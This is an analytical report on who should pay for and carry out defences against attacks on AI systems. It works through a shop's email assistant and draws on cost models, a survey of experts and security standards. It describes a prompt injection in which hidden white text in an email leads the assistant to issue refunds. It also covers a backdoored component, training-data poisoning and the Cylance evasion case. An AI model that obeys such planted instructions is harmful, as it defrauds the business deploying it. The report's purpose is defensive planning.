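Skipping a defence can also be a sound decision. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build "robust" models, meaning models trained to be hard for attackers to fool, because this training usually costs more than it saves. They still want the system as a whole protected, and argue that cheaper changes around the model can often achieve this.

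Adversarial training takes extra computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and both drawbacks count against hardening. Raff and colleagues, citing research from 2018, say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and a company that retrains every quarter needs the extra computation each time. Accuracy falls because robust models don't use clues that are useful but easy to manipulate.

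To compare these costs with the benefit, let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy that hardening sacrifices. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. Both assumptions favour hardening. The ordinary model's total error rate is then

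(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *Ap*

and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when *z* is smaller than *Ap*. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. *Ap* is then 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if building it costs nothing.

If the extra training adds an amount *D* to the cost of each prediction, hardening saves money only when an error costs more than *D* ÷ (*Ap* − *z*). A robust model with 94.5% accuracy would make 45 fewer errors in every 10,000 predictions than the ordinary one. If hardening adds 10 cents to the cost of each prediction, an error must cost more than about €22 for the company to gain. If hardening lowers accuracy by more than *Ap*, it loses money however expensive errors are, as long as they all cost the same.

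A mistake often causes a larger loss when an attacker exploits it than when an honest customer is involved. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves a loan by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court may order its return, but a fraudster may already have moved it out of reach. The expected-loss figures allow for this difference. Suppose a hardened model mishandles one more honest email in every 100, and each mistake costs the shop €10 in staff time and goodwill, or about €1,000 a month in total. With the €200 limit, the model would save only €100 a month even if it stopped every attack, so using it would lose the shop money. With the €20,000 limit, it could save €10,000 a month. The shop should still consider lowering the limit first, unless it regularly has to refund large orders quickly.

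Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record. They rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, and find a realistic need for a robust model in only two, both of them evasion attacks, where the attacker knows either some details of the model or almost none. They consider data theft through a model's answers largely solvable by other means, and poisoning unrealistic.

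These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the one on poisoning now looks less well supported. It rests partly on the idea that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the size of the dataset, which undermines that reasoning for large language models.

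Their case studies are more persuasive. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition in a Chinese government tax system and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the system should have required people to register in person for a cryptographic key that would prove their identity. That would have protected the money without a better face-recognition model.

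In another case, they thought hardening was one of the few workable options. Researchers reverse-engineered an antivirus product from Cylance, found text that it associated with trusted programs, and showed that adding this text to malicious files made the product accept them. Cylance could not keep attackers away from its model because it sold the product to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and study it.

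Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for targets such as banks where a successful attack pays well, and for companies whose models are used in other firms' products. They expect robustness to matter more over time, since attackers will target the model once better security blocks easier attacks.

### When the system acts on strangers' text

Attacking the shop's assistant takes only an email, which is about as easy as an attack can be, so the argument that attackers have easier options does not apply here. OWASP notes that attacks on agents are often written in plain language, so turning a published demonstration into a real attack takes very little work. It therefore sets the multiplier for a demonstrated attack at 0.97, almost the same as for one already in use.

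Some of the simpler protections are also less useful here. Raff and colleagues suggest restricting who can get a prediction, such as by requiring customers to register with a credit card. The shop could ask for an order number before the assistant handles a complaint, but a fraudster can get one by buying something cheap. A stricter barrier would also turn away honest customers, and the shop has to hear from them when something goes wrong.

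The potential harm is also greater, because one misread email can lead the assistant to misuse every permission it has, while a classifier that misreads one input makes only one wrong prediction. The low probabilities that Raff and colleagues assigned to attacks on the average company in 2023 are a poor guide for such systems.

This is a good reply to the claim that attacks are unlikely, but a weaker argument for hardening the model, because OWASP itself recommends limiting an agent's tools and freedom when those create the risk. Raff and colleagues also favour human-written rules around the model. Both positions support using the €50 rule before an expensive attempt to make the language model itself more resistant.

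The model company has the strongest case for hardening. It falls under the exception for firms whose models go into other products, and it can spread the cost of one training effort over a very large number of predictions. In the earlier formula, *D* could then be tiny, whoever pays it. If the software firm or the shop trained a more robust language model just for refund emails, it would bear the whole cost and still need a refund limit for the attacks that got through.

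### The expertise each party needs

OWASP assumes that scoring an agent requires several roles. A lead assessor needs deep knowledge of both AI and security, developers explain how the system works, and the system's owner judges how important it is and how much risk is acceptable. OWASP describes these roles as belonging to one organisation, but in the shop's case they are spread over several companies, so each company needs enough expertise to produce its part of the estimate and understand the figures it receives.

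For this, the shop needs someone who knows its refund records, has the authority to accept a loss and will ask the software firm for a success rate. That person does not need to be a machine-learning specialist. The software firm has to say which version of the assistant the rate describes, which tools were connected and which attacks it covers.

| Party | Expertise it needs | Question it must be able to answer |
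|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the model company) | Training language models, checking training data and testing models against hostile text | How often does this version of the model follow planted instructions, and in what tests? |
| Application builder (the software firm) | Application security, the design of tools and permissions, and the model's behaviour inside the product | How often does a hostile email lead to a refund, and what is the most the assistant could do if an attacker fooled it? |
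| Deployer (the shop) | Knowledge of its customers, refunds and fraud, and the authority to set limits | How many emails arrive, how many are likely to be malicious, how much can each success cost, and how much loss is acceptable? |
| Validator (the testing firm) | Skill at attacking models and ordinary software, and enough statistics to judge a small sample | Does the claimed success rate hold for this configuration when the attacker adapts to its defences? |

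## Principles for deciding who should bear a duty

The shop and its suppliers could agree on every figure in a loss estimate and still disagree about who should act on it. The shop might argue that the model company made the part that fails. The model company might reply that it never advised anyone to connect its model to a payment system. People in such disputes tend to rely on one of five principles, which give the duty to whoever controls the faulty component, knows about the risk, can prevent the harm most cheaply, benefits from the system, or can afford to compensate the victims.

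### Five principles and where each fails

Control matters because nobody can carry out a duty without access to the thing that has to change. Only the model company can retrain its language model, so a contract that made the shop responsible for the model's weights would achieve nothing. But ruling out the parties without control often leaves more than one. The model company, the software firm and the shop could each do something to stop the refund in the white-text email. Control may also be of little use to a party that doesn't know it needs to act. The software firm can delete the backdoored adapter at any time but has no reason to because it can't see the backdoor.

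A party that knows about a risk can act before any harm occurs, and it seems unfair to blame one that could not have known. But what a party could have found out with reasonable effort is a better test than what it actually knew. A duty that depended on actual knowledge would reward companies for not looking, and the misunderstandings that Mink and colleagues recorded would have excused the companies concerned. Knowledge is also easier to pass on than control. If the model company learns that a certain wording gets past its model, it can tell the software firm the same day. It should therefore have a duty to warn others even when somebody else is better placed to fix the problem.

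The principle of lowest cost comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed replacing fault-based rules with simpler rules of strict liability, under which the "cheapest cost avoider" pays for harm even if it was not careless. He wanted to minimise three kinds of cost. The first is the cost of accidents and their prevention, which for the shop is the stolen refunds plus the price of the defences. Risk-spreading costs arise when a loss falls on someone who cannot easily absorb or share it. Administrative costs include the time that lawyers and investigators spend working out who should pay.

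Identifying the cheapest avoider requires knowing what each possible defence would cost, and every party has a reason to exaggerate its own costs. The answer can also change, for example if the model company finds a cheaper way to train its model. A more basic problem is that one party's precautions cannot always replace another's.

Assigning a duty to whoever benefits seems fair, but more than one party usually benefits. The shop saves wages, the software firm collects a subscription and the model company charges for every token. The party that gains most may also be the least able to prevent an attack. Benefit is more useful for deciding whether a company may impose a risk on outsiders. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the law of compensation for harm treats private and public benefits differently. Someone who exposes others to a risk they do not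 impose in return, purely for private benefit, is liable however large that benefit is. For activities with a public benefit, the law compares the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them. On this view, if the assistant leaked customers' addresses, the shop could not excuse itself by showing that it had saved more in wages than the customers had lost.

The ability to compensate matters once prevention has failed, and corresponds to Calabresi's risk-spreading costs. A large model company could absorb a €40,000 loss that would ruin a small shop. But if the model company reimbursed every stolen refund, the shop would have less reason to keep its limit at €200, and the model company could not see if the shop raised it. The parties can avoid this by separating the duty to prevent losses from the duty to compensate for them. The shop could remain responsible for the limit and bear the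 first few hundred euros of any loss, while an insurer or a supplier covers the rest.

### How separate efforts combine

Whether one party's precautions can replace another's depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three cases, which he illustrates with the defence of a city. In the total effort case, the strength of the city's wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest link case, security depends on the lowest point of the wall, where attackers can cross. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and its security depends on the highest one.

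In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an amount of effort *x*, which costs it *c* per unit, and gains *v* if the system works. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the parties' efforts. Each extra unit of *F* raises the probability by less than the one before.

Detecting repeated probing is roughly a case of total effort, because each party that watches for it adds to the chance that somebody notices. Suppose the shop and the software firm can both monitor for probing, and an hour of monitoring by either is equally useful. A successful attack would cost the shop €10,000 and the software firm €3,000 in lost business. An hour of monitoring costs the shop €50, because its staff have to read emails by hand, and costs the software firm €20. The shop's potential loss is therefore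 200 times its hourly cost, while the software firm's is 150 times. Varian's model predicts that the shop will do all the monitoring, even though the software firm could do it more cheaply.

The shop will also stop too early. It will pay for another hour only if that hour reduces the chance of a successful attack by at least 0.5 percentage points (€50 ÷ €10,000). If the two companies were one, the software firm's staff would do the work and would continue until another hour reduced the chance by less than about 0.15 points (€20 ÷ €13,000). A duty on the software firm could correct both problems, as long as it made the firm take the shop's losses into account.

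A backdoored component is a weakest-link attack. If the assistant uses four downloaded components, thorough checks by three of the publishers do not make up for a fourth who checks nothing. Poisoned training data can work the same way when several suppliers contribute to a dataset, since Souly and colleagues found that a small number of documents can be enough. In weakest-link cases, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party, so the party with the least at stake relative to its costs determines how safe the system is. If the parties' costs differ, a longer supply chain makes the system less safe, because it is more likely to include someone for whom care is expensive.

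A prompt injection aimed at obtaining refunds is closer to the best-shot case. If the software firm's code caps refunds at €500 and the shop's payment system caps them at €200, an attacker can get at most €200, and the software firm's cap adds no protection. The party that can set a good limit at the lowest cost should therefore do so. However, each company may assume that another has already done it, as in the white-text example.

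Many systems mix these cases. The refund limit is enough protection on its own only if it covers every way of paying out. If the assistant can also issue gift vouchers and the limit doesn't apply to them, the attacker will ask for vouchers.

These distinctions limit the use of Calabresi's test. Varian, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, notes that placing all the liability on the party with the lowest costs is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as the total-effort case. This approach can fail badly when security depends on the weakest link. If the software firm had to reimburse everyone for every backdoor, the publishers of the other components would have no financial reason to check their work. Each party instead needs its own standard of care and should pay only if it falls below that standard, as in negligence law. Varian shows that such a rule can also produce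 the right amount of effort in the total-effort case, although whoever sets the standard has to know that amount.

A published standard also helps when security depends on the least careful publisher. If each publisher expects the others to do very little, its best choice is to do very little too, and this can persist even though all of them would prefer more care. A standard gives them a common level of care to expect from one another.

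Varian also considers an attacker who spends effort to make the system fail. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost of effort to what it stands to lose or gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacks continue. In refund fraud, the thief gains what the shop loses, so the outcome depends on whose effort costs less. This is another reason to give the work of defense to a party that can do it at low cost.

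### An example with 100 deployers

A larger example, with invented figures, shows how the lowest-cost principle works and how easily the answer changes. Suppose 100 companies deploy assistants built on the same language model, and each expects to lose €50,000 a year to prompt injection. The model's developer could add a defence that costs €1 million a year and reduces losses by 40%. Each deployer could restrict its assistant's permissions for €5,000 a year and reduce its own losses by 80%. If both measures are adopted, the model defence removes 40% of the losses that remain after the restrictions.

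| Defences | Cost of defences | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €5 million | €5 million |
| Model defence only | €1 million | €3 million | €4 million |
| Restricted permissions only | €0.5 million | €1 million | €1.5 million |
| Both | €1.5 million | €0.6 million | €2.1 million |
| Half the deployers restrict permissions, no model defence | €0.25 million | €3 million | €3.25 million |
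| Half the deployers restrict permissions, with the model defence | €1.25 million | €1.8 million | €3.05 million |

If every deployer can restrict permissions, they should all do so, and the developer should not add the model defence. Once the deployers have acted, that defence would cost the developer €1 million and prevent only €400,000 in losses. It would be worth adding if the deployers did nothing, because it would lower the total from €5 million to €4 million.

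The answer changes if half the deployers cannot restrict permissions, perhaps because their assistants must make large payments without human approval. The model defence then prevents €1.2 million in losses and is worth its cost. With these figures, the developer should act if at least 38 of the 100 deployers cannot restrict permissions.

The number of deployers matters too. When all of them can restrict permissions, the model defence saves each one a further €4,000, so it pays for itself once there are more than 250. With 1,000 deployers, the total cost would be €15 million with restrictions alone and €12 million with the model defence added. This fits the exception that Raff and colleagues made for companies whose models go into other firms' products. A small developer and a large one could therefore have different duties even if their models had the same weakness.

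The assumption about overlap also matters. If the model defence stops only attacks that restricted permissions would have stopped anyway, it is useless to a deployer with restrictions in place. In the case where half the deployers have no restrictions, the total would then be €3.25 million with or without the model defence, and the developer would have no reason to build it. A validator could discover this overlap only by testing the two defences together.

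Parties also won't necessarily adopt the measures with the lowest total cost. A deployer that can spend €5,000 to save €40,000 needs little encouragement if it knows about the risk and the €5,000 includes any business it loses because the assistant can do less. The developer bears none of the losses from attacks and would have to recover the €1 million it spends from its customers. The 50 deployers that cannot restrict permissions would save €20,000 each, so even if they paid the developer all of that, it would only break even. The other 50 would save €4,000 each, but any of them might refuse to contribute and hope that the rest would pay. A legal duty, or a higher price for everyone, could solve this problem.

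Administrative costs, in Calabresi's sense, hardly affect the result here. One developer is easier to supervise than 100 deployers, but supervision would have to cost €25,000 per deployer before the model defence alone became cheaper.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

If deployers can usually prevent the harm more cheaply, a regulator might decide to place a duty only on them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make the final product less safe. Their model has a generalist, which creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets minimum safety levels, but the model leaves out how it chooses them. The game proceeds as follows:

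1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the future revenue.
3. The generalist raises safety from zero to a level of its choice, or withdraws.
4. The specialist sees that level and either adds to it, leaves it as it is or withdraws.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies divide it. If either company has withdrawn, both get nothing.

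In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the product's revenue rises in proportion to it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. Both companies know all of this and try to maximise their own profit. Let *g* be the safety level that the generalist reaches, *s* the final level and *d* the generalist's share of revenue. With the values that Laufer and colleagues use in their worked example, the profits are

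generalist: *ds* − *g*²

specialist: (1 − *d*)*s* − (*s* − *g*)²

Suppose the companies divide the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, bringing it to 0.50. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's existing level of 0.50. The generalist can then do nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49, so the product becomes less safe. The specialist's profit falls to 0.0049, which is still better than withdrawing. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245 because it no longer spends money on safety.

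Safety falls only slightly in this case, but it could fall further. With an equal division of revenue, under the formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would reduce safety, by almost a quarter near the bottom of that range. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, and one somewhat above 0.50 would raise safety. A "weak" rule here means one slightly below what the companies would have achieved by themselves.

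In the worked example, Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their shares to maximise their combined profit. The generalist then takes about 88% of the revenue and raises safety to 0.245, while the specialist only breaks even. The final safety level is again 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum safety requirement on the specialist alone will lower safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They found the same effect by computer in a more complicated version where the companies also choose how well the product performs.

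The order in which the parties act is part of the explanation. Varian had already shown that when parties contribute to total effort one after another, the first may be able to do nothing and leave the work to the next. The result is never more reliable than if they had chosen at the same time, and it can be less reliable. A model company normally moves first, because it trains the model before anyone builds on it. A minimum safety standard for the specialist alone strengthens the model company's position, since the specialist can no longer respond to a less safe model by selling a less safe product.

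Setting minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A promise between the companies would not achieve this, because once the generalist had paid for its share, the specialist would make more money by doing less than it had agreed. A binding rule prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

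These results identify a danger but do not show how common it is. The model contains no attacker, and it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. The shop could hardly tell how well a language model resists planted instructions, so it might not pay extra for better resistance. And if a model company has never spent anything on such resistance, a duty on deployers cannot lead it to spend less. This is the case in the example with 100 deployers, where the developer has not yet built the model defence.

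The danger is greater when the developer already does useful work. Suppose half the deployers cannot restrict permissions and the developer has built its defence. If the developer used a new rule for deployers as an excuse to abandon that defence, the total cost would rise from €3.05 million to €3.25 million. A regulator that puts a duty on deployers should find out what the developer already does and require it to continue any work that is worth its cost.

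### What 272 experts thought

Models and invented figures do not show what people who work on AI risks consider a fair division of responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

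The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). General-purpose developers, such as the model company, create foundation models, while specialised developers, such as the software firm, create systems for particular uses. Deployers put AI systems into products or services, either for their own organisation or for customers. Infrastructure providers supply computing power or data. Governance actors make or enforce laws, standards and guidelines. The other two kinds were users and people whom the system affects indirectly, such as the shop's customers.

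Across nearly all the risks, the median rating for general-purpose developers was 4 or 5, and governance actors received similarly high ratings. People affected indirectly mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. One participant argued that developers choose a model's structure and default settings, which affect everything that follows. Another compared developers to social media platforms, which can limit false information more effectively than individual users can.

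One of the 24 risks was "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", and 103 of the experts said they had expertise in it. One expert commenting on this risk rejected the view that model developers were primarily responsible. The expert wrote that "the model is not where the vulnerability is" and placed it instead in the AI system around the model. The expert argued that no one expects a system to secure itself, so whoever deploys the model has to manage its known and unknown weaknesses. The expert added that it is hard to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products.

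Another participant, discussing privacy, argued more fully that the deployer should bear responsibility. The deployer decides what data to collect, what to send to the model, how long to keep the logs, who has access, and which suppliers to use and on what terms. It alone has a direct and continuing relationship with the users. The model company often doesn't know why it has received a customer's data or what the deployer promised that customer. This argument rests on the deployer's control and knowledge, and much of it also applies to prompt injection.

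A third comment gives the dissenting view some technical support. Its author started from the same weakness as David C and concluded that only safeguards outside the model can reduce the danger, though these safeguards make mistakes. This supports giving deployers substantial duties, but it doesn't show that the model company should have none, because training the model still helps. In the example with 100 deployers, the dissenting expert would be right if all of them could restrict permissions, but only partly right if half could not.

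The word "deployer" is also too broad to settle the shop's case. Under the study's definition, both the shop and the software firm could be deployers. The dissenting expert would also include the model company when it offers its model as a service. All three companies could agree that "the deployer" is responsible and still expect one of the others to set the refund limit.

The high ratings for model developers need some caution for a different reason. Saeri and colleagues defend them partly by arguing that, for some of the gravest dangers, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale. That may be true when an AI system helps someone make a weapon, but a deployer's refund limit works in time and on the scale required. The experts had also chosen their own areas of expertise, and only nine of the 227 who stated their type of employer worked for a leading AI company.

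Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve. They defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked experts for a single rating. A 5 for the model company could therefore mean that it causes the problem, has the skill to fix it or ought to take the lead. They did not ask which defences work or what they cost, so the ratings cannot show who could prevent an attack most cheaply. None of the seven categories was for independent testers, and the experts did not separately rate responsibility for implementing, validating and justifying a defence.

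## Writing the division down: standards and responsibility tables

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each kind of actor a single rating covering all its possible responsibilities. The companies behind the shop's assistant need a more exact document that lists each control (a single protective measure, such as a refund limit) and who is responsible for it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a good starting point because most of its provisions specify the kind of organisation that has to act.

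### The groups, phases and principles in ETSI's standard

The standard grew out of government advice. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI development with 21 other agencies (NCSC and CISA, 2023). The UK government later wrote a code of practice, and its technology department, DSIT, announced in *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that it planned to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard that December.

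The standard is voluntary. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. The shop could still make the standard binding on the software firm by writing it into their contract.

ETSI divides the supply chain into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. End-users use the system as employees or consumers. Affected Entities are people and other technologies that the system affects only indirectly.

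One organisation can belong to several groups. The model company and the software firm are both Developers. The software firm may also be a System Operator, because ETSI's definition of that group includes businesses that deploy a system for others under contract. The shop is a System Operator and, since it controls the customers' emails, also a Data Custodian. Its staff are End-users.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

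| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities |
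| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

ETSI lists numbered provisions under each principle. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet provisions worded with "shall", which are requirements, but can decline those worded with "should", which are recommendations. The difference is easy to miss, and it matters a good deal for testing.

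### How the provisions divide the work

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires both Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, so the shop can't leave this entirely to its suppliers. But ETSI does not define how much a system has to withstand, and it accepts in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after the parties have applied their controls. The shop and the software firm still have to agree on what attack success rate or loss they will tolerate.

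Provision 5.1.2-6 more specifically requires Developers and System Operators to give the system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risk of those permissions. This covers the assistant's access to the payment system, and limiting that access is the cheapest way for the shop to reduce its losses.

ETSI makes the System Operator mainly responsible for justifying a defence. The operator has to choose controls by weighing their cost and its own tolerance for risk (5.1.3-1.3). This suits the shop's case because only the shop has the refund figures.

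Provision 5.1.3-2 requires Developers to tell System Operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and System Operators must then tell End-users. This could have prevented the white-text fraud, because a notice that the model still sometimes followed planted instructions would have shown the software firm why it needed the €50 rule. ETSI only recommends that the notice describe the risk in detail and suggest what to do about it, so a vague sentence in the model's documentation might technically be enough.

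Under 5.2.3-3, Developers and System Operators have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the software firm cannot rely on the model company's test results alone. For poorly documented components, 5.2.3-2 requires a written justification, but only from System Operators. The software firm may not have to justify its choice of the backdoored adapter in writing unless it counts as a System Operator, but it has to assess the adapter's risks either way.

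Developers must test whatever they release (5.2.5-1), and System Operators must test the system before deploying it, with the Developers' support (5.2.5-2). But ETSI only recommends that the testers be independent (5.2.5-2.1) and that Developers share their findings with System Operators (5.2.5-3). The software firm could meet its testing requirement with its own staff and keep the detailed results to itself, as long as it disclosed the threats it could not resolve. This is a weak point, because many published defences failed once other researchers attacked them.

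The maintenance provisions have a similar gap. ETSI requires System Operators to log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1) but only recommends that they analyse the logs (5.4.2-2). It likewise only recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2).

### What the standard leaves open

ETSI names two or three groups as primarily responsible for 11 of its 13 principles. It names a single group (Developers) only for Principle 8, on documentation, and none for Principle 10. Many individual provisions are clearer, but others also name more than one group. Where human oversight is one of the controls, provision 5.1.4-3 requires "Developers and/or System Operators" to design, verify and maintain the technical measures for it. The €50 rule is a control of this kind, so the software firm and the shop could each read the provision and conclude that the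 other will build the control.

The groups also class both the model company and the software firm as Developers, so a shop that tells "the Developer" to test against hostile emails leaves it unclear which company should do the testing.

The five groups do not include validators. Independent testers appear in one recommendation, which covers only the relevance of their skills to the system. ETSI does not specify who should hire them, what access they need or who receives their report. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers assessing whether an organisation conforms to the standard.

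### Where other documents put the same control

The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA give providers more responsibility than ETSI does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which published the same text, explains that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to understand and address the risks in a system they have bought, so providers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users which risks they are accepting and advise them on using the component securely.

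The guidelines count a company that builds on someone else's component as a user of that component. The software firm is therefore the model company's user and the shop's provider, and each seller has duties to its buyer. The argument for making sellers responsible is strong for poisoned training data and backdoors, which a buyer can hardly detect. It is weaker for refund fraud, because the shop knows more about normal refunds than its suppliers do. ETSI kept the provider's duty to warn but made resistance to attack a joint duty.

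Shared-responsibility models for cloud computing start by dividing the technology into layers. Microsoft distinguishes three: the AI platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Responsibility generally goes to whoever performs the task, which depends on what the customer has bought. A customer who rents only computing infrastructure does most of the work, one who rents a platform does less, and one who buys a finished application does the least. The software firm buys a platform from the model company, while the shop buys a finished application from the software firm.

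Microsoft recommends filtering hostile input at both the platform and the application layer. Its training course, however, lists prompt injection among the risks the customer has to address. According to *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the customer should use input validation, access controls and monitoring. The list does not distinguish customers who build an application from those who buy one. The software firm could do all three, but the shop could only restrict access and monitor the results, because it cannot insert a check between the email and the model.

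CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) comes closest to solving the problem of shared duties. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, sets the rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Others may carry out or support the work, but only one answers for it. In one of its examples, a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses.
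- The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another.
- The application developer is accountable for input validation and for controlling the chatbot's access to data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot may reach and for having a plan for incidents.

This works because CoSAI has divided "prompt injection" into several controls, each with its own owner. The division is less clear elsewhere in the framework. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering" and gives the application developer only a supporting role, so who owns a filter for hostile emails could depend on what the parties call it. For a finished application, CoSAI makes the customer accountable for text that users enter and the application developer accountable for documents that the system retrieves. An email that the assistant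 fetches from the shop's mailbox could fall into either category.

CoSAI also breaks its own rule in its summary of evidence, which names two accountable parties for three of the framework's five layers. For rented infrastructure, CoSAI marks the same layers as both customer-owned and provider-managed, though it defines "customer-owned" to mean that the customer is fully accountable.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet of controls with a column for ownership. Its five roles are model provider, orchestrated service provider (which runs a platform for integrating models), application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. These suit the example better than ETSI's groups because the model company, the software firm and the shop each have a separate role. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that the matrix gives some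 controls to one party and marks others as shared, so someone still has to choose who leads on each shared control.

The matrix is also large, with 247 control objectives in 18 domains, plus a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). Bregkou lists prompt injection among the threats that the model security domain addresses, but the specific control against it, AIS-15, is in the application security domain. An organization that looked only under model security might miss it.

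NIST is taking another approach with its control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. NIST (2026) published an outline for predictive AI, such as a system that screens job applicants. Each entry gives the stage of the system's life at which the control applies, the assumptions behind it and the attack it counters, but has no field for the responsible party. NIST wrote the outline for the organisation that implements the controls, and assumes that methods such as threat modelling are the same whether that organisation or an outside vendor trained the model. The organisation has to get the vendor's cooperation itself.

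NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, AI agents and AI developers, and intends to finish the series in 2027. It renamed the project in October 2026, and the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only a concept paper and the predictive-AI outline. The shop cannot rely on the overlays yet because its assistant needs the volumes on generative AI and agents.

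The documents assign two of the shop's most important controls as follows:

| Document | Guarding against hostile text | Limiting access to data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Developers and System Operators | Developers and System Operators |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Provider of the component or system | Provider of the component or system |
| Microsoft | Whoever runs the platform and the application; in the training course, also the customer | Customer |
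| CoSAI | Model provider for content filtering, application developer for input validation | Application developer builds the limits, deploying organisation decides what data is in scope |
| NIST | Implementing organisation | Implementing organisation |

Some of the disagreement comes from terminology. The software firm is a provider, a customer or an implementing organisation, depending on the contract. A usable table should therefore name companies instead of roles.

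### A completed table for the shop

The table below follows CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per control. That party answers for the control even if another company carries it out. A different party from the one that built the control should check it. The last column lists events that require the parties to review the row. All the details are invented. The €200 limit is the lower one from the loss estimate.

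| Control | Accountable | Who carries it out | Who checks it | Evidence to hand over | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist planted instructions | Model company | Model company | Software firm, with its own hostile emails | Test results for this version, list of known weaknesses | New model version |
| Comparing refunds with orders and holding them once a customer's monthly total passes €50 | Software firm | Software firm | Testing firm | Attack success rate, with the version, tools and attacks tested | Change to the model, instructions or tools |
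| Approving or refusing held refunds | Shop | Shop's staff | Testing firm, with planted requests | Log of decisions | Staff approve a planted request |
| Limiting the payout per email to €200 across all payment methods | Shop | Shop, in its payment system | Testing firm | Record of settings and of blocked test payouts | New payment method or higher limit |
| Vetting downloaded components | Software firm | Software firm | Testing firm | List of components with sources and hashes | New or updated component |
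| Screening emails before monthly training | Software firm | Software firm, from emails the shop exports | Shop's fraud staff, on a sample | Number of emails per customer, list of removals | New source of training data |
| Watching for repeated probing | Software firm | Software firm, using the shop's mail logs | Testing firm, with an unannounced series of emails | Monthly list of alerts | Missed test series or confirmed fraud |
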